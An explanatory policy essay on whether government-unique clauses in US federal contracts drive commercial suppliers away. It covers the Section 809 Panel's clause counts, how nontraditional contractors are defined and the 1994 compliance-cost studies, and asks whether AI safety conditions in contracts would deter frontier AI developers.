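# Do government-unique contract clauses drive commercial technology suppliers away, and would AI safety conditions do the same?

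## What government-unique clauses are and what the deterrence argument claims

Much of the technology that the United States government buys is also sold to other customers, including office software, cloud storage, satellite images and, more recently, access to artificial intelligence models. Federal contracts for these products share many terms with the contracts a bank or hospital would sign, but they also contain *government-unique clauses*, which are terms that the government requires and that private buyers of the same product normally do not.

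Critics of federal purchasing have long argued that these clauses drive commercial firms away. The Advisory Panel on Streamlining and Codifying Acquisition Regulations (2018), usually called the Section 809 Panel, made this argument in a report on Defense Department purchasing. The panel accepted that the clauses serve worthwhile purposes and that each can often be justified on its own. But it argued that together they discourage commercial suppliers from joining the defense supply chain by adding cost, complexity and risk. Opponents of safety requirements in federal AI contracts now use the same reasoning.

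### The government as buyer and as sovereign

The panel traced the problem to two roles that the government plays at once. As a buyer, it wants what any customer wants, and its contracts cover inspection, delivery, invoicing, the transfer of title and what happens if either side ends the deal. A typical example is the 2002 text of *Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Items*, a standard clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for US federal purchasing. It requires the contractor to deliver only items that meet the contract's requirements and lets the government demand repair or replacement of faulty ones at no extra charge.

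As a sovereign, the government uses its contracts to advance public policies that may have nothing to do with the product. For example, Subpart 26.6 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation has contracting officers insert a clause encouraging companies to ban texting while driving by staff who use company vehicles, or their own vehicles on government business. A firm that sells accounting software receives the same clause as a trucking company. The policy is sensible and probably costs little to follow, and it is hard to imagine a supplier leaving the federal market over it. The panel argued that such clauses accumulate, and that many of them concern how a company runs itself, whereas a buyer would care only about what the company delivers.

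The two roles sometimes overlap. Contracting officers may adapt most of the standard commercial terms to customary business practice, but they may not change the paragraphs on payment, invoices and disputes, because those implement statutes. Payment terms can therefore be government-unique even though payment is a buyer's concern.

### The rules for commercial buying

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) applies across federal agencies, and the Defense Department adds its own supplement, the DFARS. *Commercial buying* is the federal purchase of products or services of a type sold to the public, under simplified rules in Part 12 of the FAR. Under the current version of Part 12, from the *FAR Overhaul*, agencies must buy commercial products when these meet their needs. They must use fixed prices as far as practicable and may not use contracts that reimburse the supplier's costs. They generally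 take software under the same license as the public.

These simplified rules go back to the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 (FASA). Its drafters had found that even a simple commercial purchase could carry 50 or more standard clauses, many of them triggered only by the contract's dollar value. FASA limited the clauses in commercial contracts, as far as practicable, to those that carry out a law or executive order applicable to commercial purchases and those consistent with standard commercial practice. It also exempted commercial purchases from laws passed after October 13, 1994, unless a law carried criminal or civil penalties, a law expressly overrode the exemption, or the FAR Council (the body that maintains the regulation) found in writing that an exemption would be against the government's interests.

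Despite the filter, the panel's count of government-unique provisions and clauses for commercial buying rose from 57 in 1995 to 165 in 2017. A rewrite in 2025 cut the provisions and clauses in Part 12 from 154 to 108, according to Mondaq's *FAR Council Issues Rewrites to FAR Parts 8 and 12*, but that count uses a different method from the panel's, so the figures do not form one series. Agencies already apply the rewritten text through temporary deviations from the codified rules. The formal rulemaking began only in June 2026, when the White House budget office (OMB, 2026) announced the first of three packages of proposed rules.

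Some clauses reach subcontractors through a *flowdown*, a requirement that the contractor pass the clause on to them. For example, the last paragraph of the texting clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation requires the contractor to insert the substance of the clause in every subcontract above a small dollar threshold. The inserted text must include that paragraph, so the subcontractor must do the same in its own subcontracts. A company that has never dealt with a federal agency can therefore become subject to government-unique clauses through one of its customers.

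Agencies and suppliers can avoid most of these requirements by using an *other transaction agreement*, a federal agreement outside most standard procurement rules. Agencies use these agreements mainly for research, prototypes and follow-on production. The parties have more freedom to write their own terms, and AI companies have done some of their defense work under such agreements.

### Who counts as a nontraditional contractor

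Studies of deterrence must distinguish outsiders from established suppliers. An outsider is usually called a *nontraditional contractor*, meaning a firm that does little or no regulated defense business. The exact test varies, and the two main versions can classify the same firm differently.

One test is the dollar value of a firm's defense work. In *Identifying and Eliminating Barriers Faced by Nontraditional Department of Defense Suppliers* (2014), Amy Cox, Nancy Moore and Clifford Grammich of RAND, a nonprofit research organization, counted a firm as nontraditional if its defense contracts and subcontracts totaled no more than $500,000. They took that limit from the law that ordered their study, in which Congress asked for a review of the barriers such firms may face in selling to the Defense Department. The department's purchasing is highly concentrated, with ten suppliers accounting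 for about a third of it in fiscal year 2011.

The other test is based on accounting rules, regardless of the amount. Section 3014 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code covers any entity that is not performing a defense contract or subcontract subject to full coverage under the cost accounting standards, and has not performed one for at least a year before the government seeks offers. These standards are federal rules on how a contractor measures its costs and charges them to government work. Under full coverage, a contractor must follow all nineteen standards and formally disclose its accounting practices.

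Many defense contracts never trigger full coverage, as the lawyers Alex Major and Franklin Turner explain in *A Field Guide To NDC Status* (The Government Contractor, 2026). Small businesses, commercial purchases, and fixed-price contracts won in competition are exempt from the standards. A company can sell hundreds of millions of dollars of goods to the military each year and still be nontraditional if all its contracts are exempt. In Major and Turner's reading, foreign manufacturers automatically qualify as nontraditional because only two of the standards can ever apply to them. The test also applies separately to each company in a corporate group, so a parent and its subsidiary may have different statuses.

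OpenAI's classification depends on which test is used. On June 16, 2025, the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, announced an other transaction agreement worth up to $200 million with OpenAI Public Sector LLC. The department committed $1,999,998 at signing, according to its *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025). That is about four times RAND's limit, so if the agreement counts as a contract, the company stopped being an outsider under the money test that day. It was still an outsider under the statute. The contract-data site HigherGov's entry for the agreement, *HQ08832590012*, lists it as exempt from the cost accounting standards and as having significant nontraditional participation.

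The label also has legal effects. Major and Turner write that since December 2025 a statute has exempted nontraditional contractors selling to the Defense Department from certifying their cost data, following the FAR's rules on allowable costs and meeting the department's requirements for contractors' business systems. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12*, in force since February 2026, also lets contracting officers treat anything such a firm sells as a commercial product.

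The law that created the exemptions also raised the contract value at which the cost accounting standards apply, from $2.5 million to $35 million. As that change takes effect, established suppliers can become nontraditional a year after their last fully covered contract ends. The number of nontraditional contractors under the statutory test could therefore rise through reclassification alone, even if no new firms enter the market.

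### Five responses to an unwelcome clause

A company that dislikes a clause has five options. It can refuse to enter the federal market, or leave if it already sells to the government. It can segregate, which means serving the government through a separate unit, company or product so that the government's rules do not apply to its commercial business. It can accept the clause and charge more, or it can negotiate to have the clause changed or dropped.

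*Deterrence* means that a supplier decides not to enter the federal market, or to leave it, because of the contract terms. When a company instead separates its government business, charges more or negotiates successfully, the government still gets a product, though perhaps a more expensive one or a version that lags behind what private customers have. These are real losses, but much writing on the subject does not distinguish them from deterrence. The Section 809 Panel, for example, wrote in a single sentence that the clauses had pushed companies away from the Defense Department "or into government-unique business entities," although a company that sets up such an entity has stayed in the market.

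The argument is only about firms that stay away "because of the terms." A firm that has never heard of a federal opportunity, or that gives up on a slow bidding process, stays out for a different reason. RAND's interviewees complained of both poor communication and cumbersome bidding, and simplifying the contract clauses would not solve either problem.

A supplier can negotiate many of the terms the government asks for as a buyer, but very few of those it imposes by statute or executive order. In commercial buying, an agency may waive or adapt a clause only if the clause does not implement a statute or executive order, the contracting officer finds it inconsistent with customary commercial practice, and a senior official approves. Of the roughly 80 entries in Part 12's table of required clauses, all but seven implement a statute or executive order.

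Suppliers have more room to negotiate under other transaction agreements, and when they are important to the buyer. In February 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the Pentagon was willing to let the company build its own "safety stack," a layered system of protections around its models. He announced an agreement a few hours later. According to Fortune's *OpenAI in talks with Pentagon after Anthropic blowup* (2026), the deal came at the end of a week in which a dispute between the Pentagon and OpenAI's rival Anthropic led to the apparent cancellation of Anthropic's federal contracts.

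### When a supplier will sell

Which response a company chooses depends largely on what the federal market is worth to it. The *participation condition* puts this as a comparison. A supplier sells to the government if

federal profit + strategic benefit > fixed compliance cost + expected liability + spillover cost.

*Federal profit* is the margin on sales to the government. *Strategic benefit* covers gains outside that margin, such as a reputation that helps win other customers. *Fixed compliance cost* is what the supplier must spend however much it sells to the government, for instance on lawyers, training and record systems. *Expected liability* is the penalty for breaking a rule multiplied by the chance of incurring it. *Spillover cost* is the cost a government term imposes on a supplier's sales to other customers. It arises when a supplier makes one product for all its customers and must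 alter it to satisfy the government, or when a rule governs the conduct of the whole company.

The figures in this example are invented. Both companies earn a 20% margin on federal sales and face $0.6 million in fixed compliance costs. Strategic benefit and expected liability are set to zero to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Invented case | Federal profit | Fixed cost | Spillover cost | Outcome |
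|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm with $2 million of federal sales | $0.4 million | $0.6 million | none | Stays out, $0.2 million short |
| Large firm with $200 million of federal sales | $40 million | $0.6 million | none | Sells, $39.4 million ahead |
| The large firm, facing a clause that costs 0.3% of its $20 billion of commercial revenue | $40 million | $0.6 million | $60 million | Refuses, $20.6 million short |

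The $0.6 million in fixed costs keeps the small firm out, because it would need more than $3 million in federal sales to cover them, and a supplier new to the market can seldom count on that. Those costs are trivial for the large firm. It is deterred by clauses that affect its commercial business, which is a hundred times the size of its federal one. It would accept a clause that cost up to just under 0.2% of its commercial revenue and refuse a more expensive one.

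The same comparison applies to the other responses. Suppose the large firm could build a separate government version of its product for $5 million a year and keep the clause away from its other customers. It would then come out more than $34 million ahead and keep selling to the government. Either firm could also cover its shortfall by raising its federal prices by a little over 10%, if the government would pay. A clause that appears in the table to drive a firm out may therefore lead it to segregate its government product or charge more instead.

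Real suppliers know these quantities only roughly, and they know very little about the strategic benefit. The condition still helps interpret evidence, because a finding about one kind of firm may not apply to another. For example, evidence that small software companies stay away because of paperwork reveals little about how a company with billions in commercial revenue would behave, and vice versa.

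### The argument in five premises

Applying the deterrence argument to AI requires two more definitions. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A *safety condition* is a contract term that makes a federal AI purchase depend on testing, a safety framework, incident reports or similar measures. The full argument against safety conditions is as follows.

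1. Many government-unique clauses apply to commercial buying.
2. These clauses are costly to suppliers.
3. Suppliers respond to the cost by staying away from the federal market.
4. Removing clauses brings suppliers in, and adding clauses drives suppliers out.
5. Safety conditions would act on frontier developers in the same way.

The argument depends on all five, and none follows from the ones before it. A long list of clauses may include many that, like the texting clause, cost little. Any one contract contains only the clauses from Part 12's table that apply to the purchase. Suppliers may respond to costly clauses by raising prices or setting up separate subsidiaries, without leaving the market.

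The step from premise 3 to premise 4 is easy to miss. Even if the clauses together keep a firm out, removing a few may not bring it in, because the firm enters only when their total cost falls below what it stands to gain. Adding a clause is also not simply the reverse of removing one, because an established supplier has already paid to set up its compliance systems and weighs only the extra cost and what it still has to spend each year. A newcomer faces the full cost, so the same clause can keep new firms out while every existing supplier stays.

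The kind of evidence matters most for premises 3 and 4. *Stated evidence* is what firms say they would do, in interviews, surveys and comments on proposed rules. *Revealed evidence* is what they are observed doing when the terms change. Stated evidence is much easier to collect and can include reasons that don't appear in any contract record. But a company that wants a clause removed has an incentive to say it might leave, even if it wouldn't.

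Premise 5 is that AI safety conditions would affect developers as other government-unique clauses affect commercial suppliers. It could be false even if the other four premises were true of commercial suppliers in general. It would hold for a frontier developer if safety conditions cost the developer more than its federal work is worth, counting spillover onto its commercial sales and any strategic benefit. That depends on how much of the required testing and reporting the developer already does for other customers or under other laws, and on whether the condition covers only the model the government buys or how the company trains and releases all its models.

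## What the Section 809 Panel found and how it reached its conclusion

Premise 1 is that many government-unique clauses apply to commercial buying. The main evidence for it is a clause count that the Section 809 Panel published in January 2018. The panel also argued that the clauses keep suppliers away, which is premise 3. Anyone can check the count against published regulations, but the argument about suppliers is much harder to check because it came mostly from meetings.

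### Who sat on the panel and how it worked

Congress created the panel through Section 809 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2016. Its task was to recommend ways to streamline defense purchasing, according to *Congressional Blue Ribbon Panel Recommends Major Changes to DoD*, a summary by the law firm Pillsbury. A Section 809 Panel handout lists 18 commissioners, with Deidre Lee as chair. David Drabkin had replaced her by the time the panel finished in January 2019.

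Several commissioners were serving or retired generals and admirals, and some had worked for both the government and its contractors. According to a biography in Defense News, Laurence Trowel had represented the Air Force on the council that maintains the DFARS and had run General Electric's center for government business practices. He had also helped build the system the panel was reviewing, as a team leader in the effort to write FASA into the FAR.

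Lee (2017) told the House Armed Services Committee in *Written testimony of Deidre Lee* that the Section 809 Panel's commissioners had divided into working groups on subjects such as barriers to entry and unique government policies. The full panel met monthly, and interested people could talk informally with commissioners and staff twice a month. By May 2017 the panel had met more than 200 representatives of government and industry.

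The panel's appendices list the organizations it heard from. Apple spoke about selling in the federal market, and the metals company Arconic spoke about how defense rules affect commercial suppliers. In June 2017 four technology companies joined a roundtable on barriers to entry. The working groups also interviewed Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, along with large defense contractors, law firms, trade associations and government agencies. From this evidence the panel produced 98 recommendations, which it published in an interim report and three further volumes.

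### From 57 clauses to 165

The panel counted 57 provisions and clauses that could apply when the Defense Department bought commercial products or services in 1995, and 165 in 2017. It traced all 57 to statutes. Of the 2017 total, 122 came from statutes, 20 from executive orders and 23 from agency regulations or policies. Statutes therefore accounted for about 60% of the net increase, although the panel blamed federal agencies for applying most of those statutes to commercial purchases.

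Flowdowns grew even faster. FAR clause 52.212-5 required sellers of commercial products to pass on 4 clauses to their subcontractors in 1995 and 22 in 2017. A similar list of required clauses, for contractors that sell noncommercial products but buy from commercial subcontractors, grew from 4 to 20.

The defense part of the count is the least certain because the panel took its 1995 and 2017 figures from different lists. It rose from 23 to 85, which is more than half of the whole increase. The 1995 figure came from a single DFARS clause, and the 2017 figure came from the DFARS section that prescribes provisions and clauses for commercial purchases, so some of the growth may reflect the change of list. The Coalition for Government Procurement, a contractors' association, counted only three such DFARS clauses for 1996 in *Rolling Back Clauses in Commercial Item Contracts* (2025).

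The FAR count is better supported, because two sources both found that the number of entries more than doubled. The panel counted 34 in 1995 and 80 in 2017. The Coalition for Government Procurement, using its own method, counted 28 in 1995 and 99 in January 2025.

Seven of the panel's 165 entries are laws that contractors must obey under a standard paragraph rather than separate clauses. One is the Fly American requirement, which favors US airlines for travel at government expense. FASA had exempted commercial contracts from the clauses for these laws but left the laws in force. The panel doubted that this relieved contractors of any burden. The same doubt applies to any reform that deletes a clause but keeps the underlying obligation.

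### Why no contract contains all 165

Contracting officers select the clauses that fit each purchase. A civilian agency's contract would normally contain none of the 85 DFARS clauses. Some FAR clauses exclude each other. For example, the January 2025 list includes one clause for contracts reserved entirely for small businesses and another for contracts reserved partly for them. Others apply to narrow groups of suppliers, such as companies that provide private security abroad or repair refrigeration equipment.

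The number of clauses that every commercial contract must contain is more informative. By the Coalition for Government Procurement's count, it rose from 6 in 1995 to 26 in January 2025. The original six were four general documents, such as the instructions to bidders, plus clauses on convict labor and protests after award. Some of the 26 are also general terms that any buyer would want, so not all are government-unique.

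The panel noted that before FASA even simple commercial contracts often had 50 or more clauses, but Recommendation 2 has no comparable figure for 2017. In its last volume, the panel described current commercial contracts as having "up to 165" clauses. That figure counts every clause that might apply to a commercial contract. No real contract could contain them all, and a supplier reading a particular one would find far fewer. Premise 1 still holds, because dozens of government-unique clauses can apply to commercial buying, and the number grew a great deal after a law meant to limit it.

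### How the clauses got past FASA's filter

FASA's filter had exceptions for laws that met criteria set by Congress and for laws that the FAR Council decided in writing to apply. Congress added a similar filter for rules that apply only to the Defense Department in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2017. That filter has one more exception, for laws requiring certain goods to come from American sources.

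The panel sorted the 165 clauses by how they had passed these filters. Adding its FAR and DFARS results together gives the following division.

| Basis for applying the clause | FAR | DFARS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met criteria set by Congress | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Written agency determination | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| Neither | 66 | 71 | 137 |
| Total | 80 | 85 | 165 |

In Defense News, Trowel called these results "startling." They show that the filter hardly worked. Congress had reserved the main decision for itself and given agencies limited power to make exceptions, but agencies applied most of the clauses without recording why an exception was justified.

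The 137 is not a count of unlawful clauses, however. The FASA filter covers only laws passed after October 13, 1994. Of the 34 FAR entries on FASA's starting list in 1995, 28 remained in 2017. Another 43 of the 165 clauses come from executive orders or agency policy, and FASA expressly allowed clauses that implement applicable executive orders. The panel wrote only that "an argument can be made" that the filter covered defense-only statutes.

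The division also depends on who authorized a clause, not on how much it costs to comply with. A clause that takes five minutes to satisfy and one that requires a new accounting system would both fall among the 137 if neither had a written determination. There is also no reason to think the six clauses that Congress approved cost less to comply with than the others.

### The claim that clauses drive suppliers away

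The panel argues that government-unique clauses raise a supplier's costs. To comply, a company may have to change its business processes or create new ones, and sometimes alter its manufacturing. It also risks penalties for mistakes. If the company sells only commercial products, its other customers share the cost, which gives it a reason to set up a separate company for government work. Some firms decide not to sell to the government at all. The government then has fewer suppliers to choose from and may pay more.

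The panel's commissioners gave Congress their conclusion before they published the count. *Acquisition reform panel cut restrictions so DoD can take mission first approach* (Defense News, 2017) reported that they told a May hearing that companies look at the Defense Department's rules and decide not to bother. Their examples of small rules that slow contracts down included the texting clause and a requirement to accept and circulate $1 coins.

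The panel based its claim about suppliers mainly on what people had told it. It wrote that stakeholders "have been clear" that selling commercial products to the government needs to be much simpler. In its final volume, it added that companies of various sizes had consistently complained about the number of unique terms. The companies feared "hidden compliance traps" and the overhead of compliance systems, a cost the panel called "not readily measurable."

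The companies' statements are useful evidence because they come from many kinds of company and the complaints were consistent. Fear of an unknown cost can deter a firm just as a known cost can. But if companies cannot measure what the clauses cost them, it is hard to predict how they would respond if 20 or 50 clauses were removed. A firm worried about hidden risks may stay worried while any unfamiliar terms remain.

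The panel did not sample the firms it wanted to attract. Interested people could ask for a meeting, and many of those who came had something to gain from fewer clauses. The appendices list names and topics but do not separate firms that had turned down federal work from those that already sold to the government. The group of existing suppliers was clearly large, since it included Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon.

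The panel did cite figures on departures. A forthcoming study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, found that the number of first-tier defense vendors fell substantially between 2011 and 2015. According to congressional testimony, the number of small businesses registered to sell to the federal government had fallen by more than 100,000, and the Defense Department's contract actions with small businesses had dropped by about 70% between fiscal years 2011 and 2014.

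These figures show that the supplier base shrank, but not that clauses caused it. The panel mentioned other causes, including mergers among defense companies and delays so long that some firms went out of business waiting for contracts.

Purchasing data also don't by themselves show that commercial firms left. The Defense Department's spending on commercial items fell by 29% between fiscal years 2012 and 2017, compared with 7% for everything else it bought. The panel attributed the stagnation in commercial buying to criticism from auditors and to confusion among the department's staff about which products counted as commercial and how to judge their prices. If contracting officers became more reluctant to use the commercial procedures, recorded commercial spending could fall even if no suppliers left.

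Two of the panel's own examples fit poorly with the idea that clauses are the main obstacle. One is FedEx, which the panel used to show how little the Defense Department matters to big commercial companies. FedEx received 40% of the department's contract actions in 2016, but the work brought in barely 1% of its revenue. FedEx still sold to the department, so a small federal share of revenue does not by itself lead a company to refuse federal work.

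In the other example, venture capital firms told the panel that they advise software companies to avoid federal work "even via the existing work-arounds," which include other transaction agreements. If investors warn companies away from those too, something besides the standard clauses must be part of the reason.

In Recommendation 2 and its later recommendation on flowdowns, the panel did not estimate how many suppliers the government had lost because of the clauses. Nor did it isolate the effect of any one clause, or compare firms that faced the clauses with similar firms that did not. A rough comparison was possible in principle, because civilian agencies use the FAR clauses without the DFARS ones. If clauses drive suppliers away, the supplier base for similar commercial products should have shrunk faster at the Defense Department than at civilian agencies, after allowing for changes in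 budgets.

### What the panel recommended

Recommendation 2 would have stripped commercial contracts of nearly all government-unique clauses. The panel proposed removing every existing clause from the main FAR and DFARS lists for commercial buying, including those dating from FASA, and moving a few to the standard commercial terms. A statute would apply to commercial purchases only if Congress named the filter in it and wrote that the statute applied regardless. Agencies would lose their power to make exceptions, and penalties in a law would no longer be enough to bring it into commercial contracts. The panel asked Congress to reconsider even the six clauses that had met its criteria.

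In Defense News, Trowel defended the plan as a way to return a political decision to Congress. Trowel wrote that all 122 statutes served some useful public purpose, and that it was unreasonable to ask regulators to decide which purposes belonged in a commercial purchase. This is a reasonable argument about who should decide, and it does not depend on whether the clauses deterred suppliers.

A year later, in Recommendation 92, the panel asked Congress to adopt Recommendation 2 to reduce flowdowns. The panel was worried because Congress had instead told the councils that maintain the FAR and DFARS to review the clauses those councils had applied. It expected the same bodies, using the same criteria, to reach the same result. It pointed to a 2008 law that ordered the Defense Department to plan for fewer clauses and a report that Congress required in the 2016 authorization act, and could find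 no specific action that had followed from either.

By then the panel had also made a more radical proposal, Recommendation 35, which would have replaced commercial buying with new procedures for "readily available" products. These procedures would have used simple purchase orders or contracts with minimal clauses.

### What its critics objected to

The best-informed criticism came from Bill Greenwalt and Peter Levine, who had helped write the reforms of the 1990s. They had worked on opposite sides of the Senate Armed Services Committee's staff before taking senior Pentagon posts. In *What The 809 Panel Didn’t Quite Get Right*, they accepted the count of 57 and 165 and agreed that government-unique terms drive some firms away and lead others to sell through subsidiaries and middlemen. They objected to how the panel did its work.

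Critics of the Section 809 Panel had expected it to follow the example of the Section 800 Panel, whose review of purchasing laws had led to the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act (FASA). That would have meant going through the clauses one at a time, naming those the government should waive for commercial products and explaining why. The critics thought the panel missed its chance by choosing to redesign the purchasing system instead.

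This criticism also exposes a gap in the evidence, because the panel did not assess what each clause costs, whom it affects and what the public gets from it. That assessment might have separated the few clauses that could plausibly keep a firm out of government contracting from the many that merely annoy. Without it, a reader of the panel's report cannot tell whether cutting the list in half would remove most of the burden or hardly any of it.

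Greenwalt and Levine also found the replacement scheme incoherent. The panel changed its product categories between volumes and never clearly defined the middle category, which covered readily available products that need customization. Under one reading, they wrote, the first government dollar spent on converting a Boeing 767 into a tanker would make the whole aircraft defense-unique and subject to the full set of terms. The same would apply to commercial software, which almost always needs some modification for military use. The reform could therefore have exposed some commercial suppliers to more government-unique clauses than before.

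### What became of the recommendations

Congress acted quickly on some of the panel's other work. The panel noted that in December 2017 Congress enacted all three statutory proposals from the interim report, including an exception to the rule on $1 coins. The authorization act for fiscal year 2019 included many proposals from the first volume. However, the Coalition for Government Procurement found in 2025 that the panel's advice on clauses had led to only modest changes. Its main example was a DFARS clause that limits which clauses contractors may pass down to subcontractors.

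Meanwhile, Congress was adding clauses. The authorization act that ended the coin rule for some businesses also banned products from Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security software company, and the following year's act banned certain telecommunications and video surveillance equipment. By January 2025, every commercial contract had to include clauses on both bans. Recommendation 2 would not have prevented this, because Congress could still have applied the bans by using the required wording. Unlike the rules on texting or coins, these two clauses address a security concern about the product itself.

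The largest cut came from the executive branch. The overhaul of the FAR began with an executive order on April 15, 2025, according to the legal guide *Decoding the FAR Rewrite*. Taft's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Has Begun* dates the new text for commercial buying to August 14. The rewrite cut the provisions and clauses in Part 12 by about 30% and abolished clause 52.212-5, as the law firm Crowell & Moring reported. That clause supplied 73 of the panel's 165 entries, so nobody can now repeat the panel's count on the same list.

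The available counts show the direction of change, but their totals are not comparable across rows.

| What was counted | Earlier count | Later count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR entries for commercial buying | 34 in 1995 | 80 in 2017 | Section 809 Panel |
| FAR clauses for commercial buying | 28 in 1995 | 99 in January 2025 | Coalition for Government Procurement |
| All provisions and clauses in FAR Part 12 | 154 before the rewrite | 108 after August 2025 | Crowell & Moring |
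| DFARS clauses for commercial buying | 23 in 1995 | 85 in 2017 | Section 809 Panel |
| DFARS clauses for commercial buying | 3 in 1996 | 110 in January 2025 | Coalition for Government Procurement |
| FAR flowdowns to commercial subcontractors | 4 in 1995 | 27 in January 2025 | Coalition for Government Procurement |

A 30% cut in clauses probably means a smaller cut in what suppliers must do, because a law may still bind the contractor after its clause is removed. Almost all the entries left in Part 12's table of required clauses implement a statute, which only Congress can repeal, or an executive order, which the president can revoke.

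In 2026, the Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* also replaced the text on commercial buying in the department's own supplement, the DFARS. The coalition's figure of 110 therefore describes the earlier rules.

Congress returned to the subject in the authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, according to McCarter & English's *FY2026 NDAA*. Section 1821 requires the department to list the defense-unique clauses that it may apply to commercial purchases. Section 1824 bars it from requiring contractors to pass unlisted clauses down to commercial subcontractors, according to the legal briefing *FY2026 NDAA Aims to Bolster Commercial Acquisition*. Off-the-shelf products will have separate lists, according to HKA's *Government Contracts*. Another section requires agency heads to determine in writing that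 no suitable commercial product exists before they buy a noncommercial one. This requirement addresses the reluctance among buyers that the panel had blamed for stagnant commercial purchasing.

Like Recommendation 2, the new lists exclude clauses by default, but they leave more power with the department. The panel wanted to admit only statutes that Congress had expressly applied to commercial buying. According to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the list under the new act can include clauses based on executive orders and acquisition policies. The department will again review clauses that it chose to apply, the arrangement the panel warned against in 2019.

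## How much compliance costs suppliers

Premise 2 is that government-unique clauses are costly to suppliers. Removing clauses will change a supplier's decision only if those clauses were expensive. The best-known estimates, from two 1994 studies, put the extra cost of selling to the Defense Department at nearly a fifth. Attempts to eliminate that cost saved far less. The most useful current figures are for two security requirements for technology suppliers.

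### The two estimates from 1994

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, tried to find out how much more companies spent on products for the Defense Department than on the same or similar products for commercial customers. It advertised for volunteers, and 25 manufacturing companies or divisions responded, including Boeing, Intel and 3M. Only 12 gave comparable estimates. GAO's *Cost of Products Sold to DOD* (1994) put their estimates of the added cost at 5% to 60%, with a simple average of 22% and an average of 19% when weighted by each company's federal sales.

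The companies attributed about half of the extra cost to procurement laws, regulations and practices, and the other half to contract specifications. Only the first half is close to the burden the Section 809 Panel later described. The companies had great difficulty linking costs to particular rules and had no documents to support their estimates. Several said they did not collect such data because it was unnecessary or too expensive. GAO concluded that it could not verify the size of the extra cost and stopped work on the project.

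The second, more detailed study was Coopers & Lybrand's *The Department of Defense (DoD) Regulatory Cost Premium* (1994), which aimed to estimate what the department's regulation and oversight cost industry. The consulting firm carried it out with another firm, TASC, at the request of William Perry, then the deputy defense secretary. The team studied ten contractor sites with $7.2 billion in military sales and interviewed about 1,000 people. It identified more than 120 "cost drivers," meaning rules and oversight practices that raised costs.

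The team divided each site's work into activities. It then asked managers how the cost of each activity would change if the best commercial practices replaced the department's rules and oversight, while the product stayed the same. From the answers it calculated

regulatory cost premium = compliance costs ÷ value-added costs.

Value-added costs are a site's total costs minus its spending on materials and subcontracts. For example, a site that spends $100 million in total, including $40 million on materials and subcontracts, has value-added costs of $60 million. At the ten sites' average premium of 18%, compliance would cost that site $10.8 million.

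Ten of the cost drivers accounted for nearly half of the premium. The largest was a military quality standard, at 1.7% of value-added costs. The Truth in Negotiations Act was second, at 1.3%. It requires contractors to justify their prices with detailed cost data and certify that the data are accurate. The cost accounting standards added 0.7%.

The 18% figure describes traditional defense contracting in the early 1990s, and much of it has little to do with commercial buying. Commercial purchases are exempt from both the cost accounting standards and the requirement to certify cost data, and the department stopped applying the military quality standard to new systems in February 1995. A company selling ordinary software under the commercial rules would therefore avoid several of the largest costs included in that figure.

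### Why the estimates may be too high

Contractors that found the rules burdensome stood to gain from high cost estimates, because both studies were meant to support procurement reform. The companies GAO studied had also volunteered, so firms with strong complaints may have been more likely to take part.

Even an honest manager would have found the question hard, because it meant imagining work without rules that had shaped it for years. Jeffrey Drezner and colleagues at RAND reviewed the research in 2006 and pointed out that people often described the Coopers & Lybrand results as "actual data," although the figure rested on expert opinion. They also listed earlier estimates of the premium, which ranged from 5% to 50%. Those studies used different methods and measured different things, so the range shows how little agreement there was about the size of the problem, not how much real costs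 varied.

Suppliers would do some compliance work even without the rules. A manufacturer checks quality and tracks costs for its own reasons, but a manager may count all of that work as compliance when a federal rule also requires it.

The estimates could be too low for some companies. GAO did not try to estimate what a firm with no government business would have to spend on new systems and procedures. Coopers & Lybrand counted only direct costs, such as labor. Neither study covered companies that had stayed out of the defense market because the rules looked too expensive. An average taken from established suppliers may therefore understate a newcomer's costs, even if it overstates their own.

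### What reformers managed to save

In September 1994 the department set up a trial, the Reducing Oversight Costs Reinvention Laboratory, in which officials and contractors looked for oversight they could simplify or drop. GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1996) reported that by the end of 1995 the ten participating contractors had identified savings of about $119 million, or about 1% of their $9.6 billion value-added base.

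GAO gave two explanations for the gap between 1% and 18%. First, Coopers & Lybrand had deliberately left out the benefits of the rules. Second, some of the cost drivers made good business sense, and contractors would have imposed similar requirements on themselves if the government had not.

The department objected that the 1% figure came from "work-in-progress" results, and that drawing conclusions from such early projections was "pure speculation." Many projects had no savings estimate yet, and the department expected the total to grow. It also cited one contractor that had found a premium of 9% and was aiming for annual savings of 5%. GAO replied that citing one contractor and ignoring the other nine would be misleading. Four of the ten had stopped actively looking for ideas that would add much to their savings.

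The following year's results mostly supported GAO. GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1997) reported that participants had made little progress on nine of the ten largest cost drivers, and that by July 1996 they had achieved only a small part of the projected savings. The department was closing the trial and moving its lessons into another program. The obstacles included statutes that the department could not change and disagreements with contractors over whether particular requirements were worth keeping.

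A separate working group in the department was more optimistic. RAND reports that the group examined the 24 largest cost drivers, which made up 13.4 percentage points of the Coopers & Lybrand premium, and concluded that the department could save less than half of that.

These figures measure savings from reform, not the total cost of compliance, which also includes the cost of rules that Congress refuses to repeal and a reform trial can't change. The trial shows that an estimate of total cost is a poor guide to how much a reform will save. Anyone who expects suppliers to return when the government cuts clauses needs an estimate of the savings.

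### Later attempts to measure the burden

In 2013 a group of procurement experts asked the department to repeat the Coopers & Lybrand study because the number of rules had grown. The department instead chose to look for specific requirements that were not worth their cost. For *Eliminating Requirements Imposed on Industry Where Costs Exceed Benefits*, Husband and Nicholls (2015) invited 12 of the department's largest suppliers, including Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, to send evidence in six areas.

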